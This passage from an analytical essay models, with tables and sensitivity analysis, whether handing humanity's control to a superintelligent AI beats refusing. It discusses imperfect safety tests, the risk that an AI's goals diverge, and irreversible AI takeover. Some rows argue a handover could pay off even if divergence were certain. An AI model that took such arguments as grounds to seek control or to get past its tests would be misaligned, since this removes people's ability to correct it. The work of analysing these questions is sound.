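The decision is harder when a test sometimes passes a bad AI. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk of catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Such tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan in his model is to launch early after repeated passes and keep working after failures, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

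In the made-up case, suppose a test never fails a good AI but catches only some of those that would diverge. At Stern's δ, the test is useful only if it catches more than 82% of them. If it catches fewer, people should refuse even an AI that passes. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table is again for handing over now, with one assumption changed in each row. A positive number means the handover is better than refusing forever.

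| Change | Net value at δ = 0.1% | Net value at δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.9 | 2.3 |
| λ is 2% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| AI rule has a 1% yearly chance of ending | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Extinction hazard is 1% a year on both paths | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| People would never catch up | 181 | 10.8 |
| People would steer worse than the AI | 24.7 | 7.3 |
| Chance of divergence is 50% | −41.2 | −1.4 |
| AI has a 1% chance of diverging every year | −71.0 | −1.7 |
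| Control is also worth 0.09 a year in itself | −42.9 | −3.0 |

With λ at 2%, the handover passes even at Stern's δ, because people would probably have lost control within decades anyway. λ is the yearly chance of what Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls an "exogenous nullifying event", a later event that cancels the effect of a choice. His comparison has much the same form as this one. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he compares $1 million spent on public health in poor countries, which buys an expected 10,000 years of healthy life, with $1 million spent on pandemic research that might make a lasting difference.

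Several people in the handover debate in effect argue for a high λ. Mowshowitz sees no better stable alternative to handover, short of not building superintelligence. The AI lab employee told Teslo that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that he sees no other option once it exists. Growiec and Prettner argue that companies that keep slow human decisions will lose to companies that don't. At Stern's δ, the handover passes if λ is only 0.76%, which means an even chance of losing control within about 92 years. But λ might stay low if people could hold off building superintelligence.

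A chance that AI rule ends has a similar effect, because it also shortens the loss. Growiec and Prettner expect a takeover to be irreversible because AI abilities grow so much faster than human ones. If they are right, the row where AI rule might end doesn't apply.

An extinction hazard that is the same on both paths works like a higher δ, and so does ignorance about the future. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discounts later welfare because past trends gradually stop being a guide to it, although later people would count equally if the effects on them were known. The method leaves out everything after past trends stop applying. With δ at 0.1%, a yearly chance of about 0.6% of reaching that point would be enough for the handover to pass. However, this assumes the choice makes no difference after that point, when a permanent handover would still be in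 force.

If people would never catch up, the gain is worth 200 at Stern's δ and the handover passes easily. Even an AI that was certain to diverge would be worth accepting, because the loss would be 94, so people would have no reason to wait for a test. If the gain also ended whenever people would have lost control, it would be worth 67, and the handover would still pass.

A higher δ now weakens the case for the handover, because a larger share of the gain than of the loss lies in the distant future. Bostrom found a similar reversal. If superintelligence only lengthens lives, discounting favours launching it later, but if it also makes life much better, discounting favours launching it sooner. In a version of Growiec and Prettner's model where the danger of extinction mounts as the economy grows, a higher rate of time preference reduces both the danger and the benefits.

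Divergence is a loss only if descendants would have chosen better than the AI. If they would have chosen worse by the same 0.3 a year, the expected loss of 18.8 at Stern's δ becomes a gain of 18.8. Two people who agree on δ, λ and how often the AI would overrule descendants can still differ by about 38 in how they value a handover.

The last three rows count against a handover at either δ. A single 20% chance of divergence is a mild assumption if an AI's goals can go wrong at any time. If an AI that has not yet diverged has a 1% chance of doing so each year, it will probably diverge within seventy years, and the expected loss at Stern's δ is about four times as large as under the single 20% chance.

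The original example also assumes that control has no value of its own, so people lose nothing if the AI chooses as they would have. With η at 2, the American election experiment implied that control is worth about 9% of the value of a year of life. People would lose this from the first day, which adds a loss of 0.09/(δ + λ). At Nordhaus's δ, the loss is 5.3, more than twice the net value of the handover without it. With λ at 2% and Stern's δ, including the loss would make the handover fail by 0.3 instead of passing by 4.0, so changing one assumption at a time can give a misleading picture of how secure a result is.

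### Which inputs anyone could measure

For the original example, the next table gives the value at which each input would change the answer if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Answer changes at δ = 0.1% | Answer changes at δ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until people catch up | 30 | 99 | 14 |
| Yearly gain | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Chance of divergence | 20% | 6% | 38% |
| Yearly loss after divergence | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
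| λ | 0.2% | 0.76% | never |

The time people need to catch up is probably the easiest to study, because they already delegate research to AI. For example, researchers could record how long human approval delays new drugs and how many bad drugs it stops. At the growth rates in Growiec and Prettner's model, 1.75% a year under human control and about 30% after a takeover, a hundredfold increase in wealth would take almost 250 years longer under human control. That is far beyond the 99 years at which the answer changes for Stern, but it depends on AI adding almost nothing to growth while people stay in charge.

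Surveys and spending on safety show roughly how much people value a year of life, which helps in estimating the yearly gain. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, a hundredfold rise in consumption would raise yearly welfare by almost half if η is 1.25 and by about a sixth if η is 2. A gain of 0.2 is therefore not extreme, though some of it would have to come from better health if η is 2.

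The chance of divergence matters a great deal and is much harder to measure. Developers can check whether an AI lies or disobeys, but an honest AI that wants people to flourish could still diverge. Growiec and Prettner compare three goals such an AI might have: maximizing total welfare, maximizing average welfare, or making life as good as possible for whoever is worst off. An AI with the first goal could fill the world with people whose lives are barely worth living, and one with the second could keep the population small. Even if the AI's goals matched the average person's, many people could end up with a future they never wanted. No current test can show which of these goals people in 2200 would choose.

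We also have no past cases from which to estimate λ, since humanity has never lost control of its direction. People could watch for warning signs, such as officials who can no longer do their work without AI, but would have to guess how quickly those signs lead to a permanent loss of control. Nobody can measure δ either, although it alone determines the answer in the original example.

### What the numbers cannot hold

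When Bostrom published his calculations, a commenter complained that readers would quote them in favour of speed even though they assume away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the viewpoint behind them as complete, but that if ethics is complicated, it may help to analyse one element at a time. The made-up case has the same weakness, because although it combines more elements than most such models, it includes only those that fit on a single scale of welfare.

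An irreplaceable good can't be measured on that scale, because adding 0.2 and subtracting 0.3 assumes that a gain can make up for a loss. Treating the loss of control as infinitely bad wouldn't help, because either choice could lead to it when λ is above zero.

The calculation also can't account for rights, because a right rules out some choices whatever their total value. Who decides doesn't affect the result either. At Nordhaus's δ, a handover is worth 2.3 whether voters approved it or a company imposed it on them. Castro quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and anyone who agrees would see those two handovers as very different.

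The total also averages very different outcomes. At Stern's δ, the expected loss of 18.8 comes from an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 94. A society might reasonably refuse that gamble on its descendants' behalf even if handing over control were slightly better on average.
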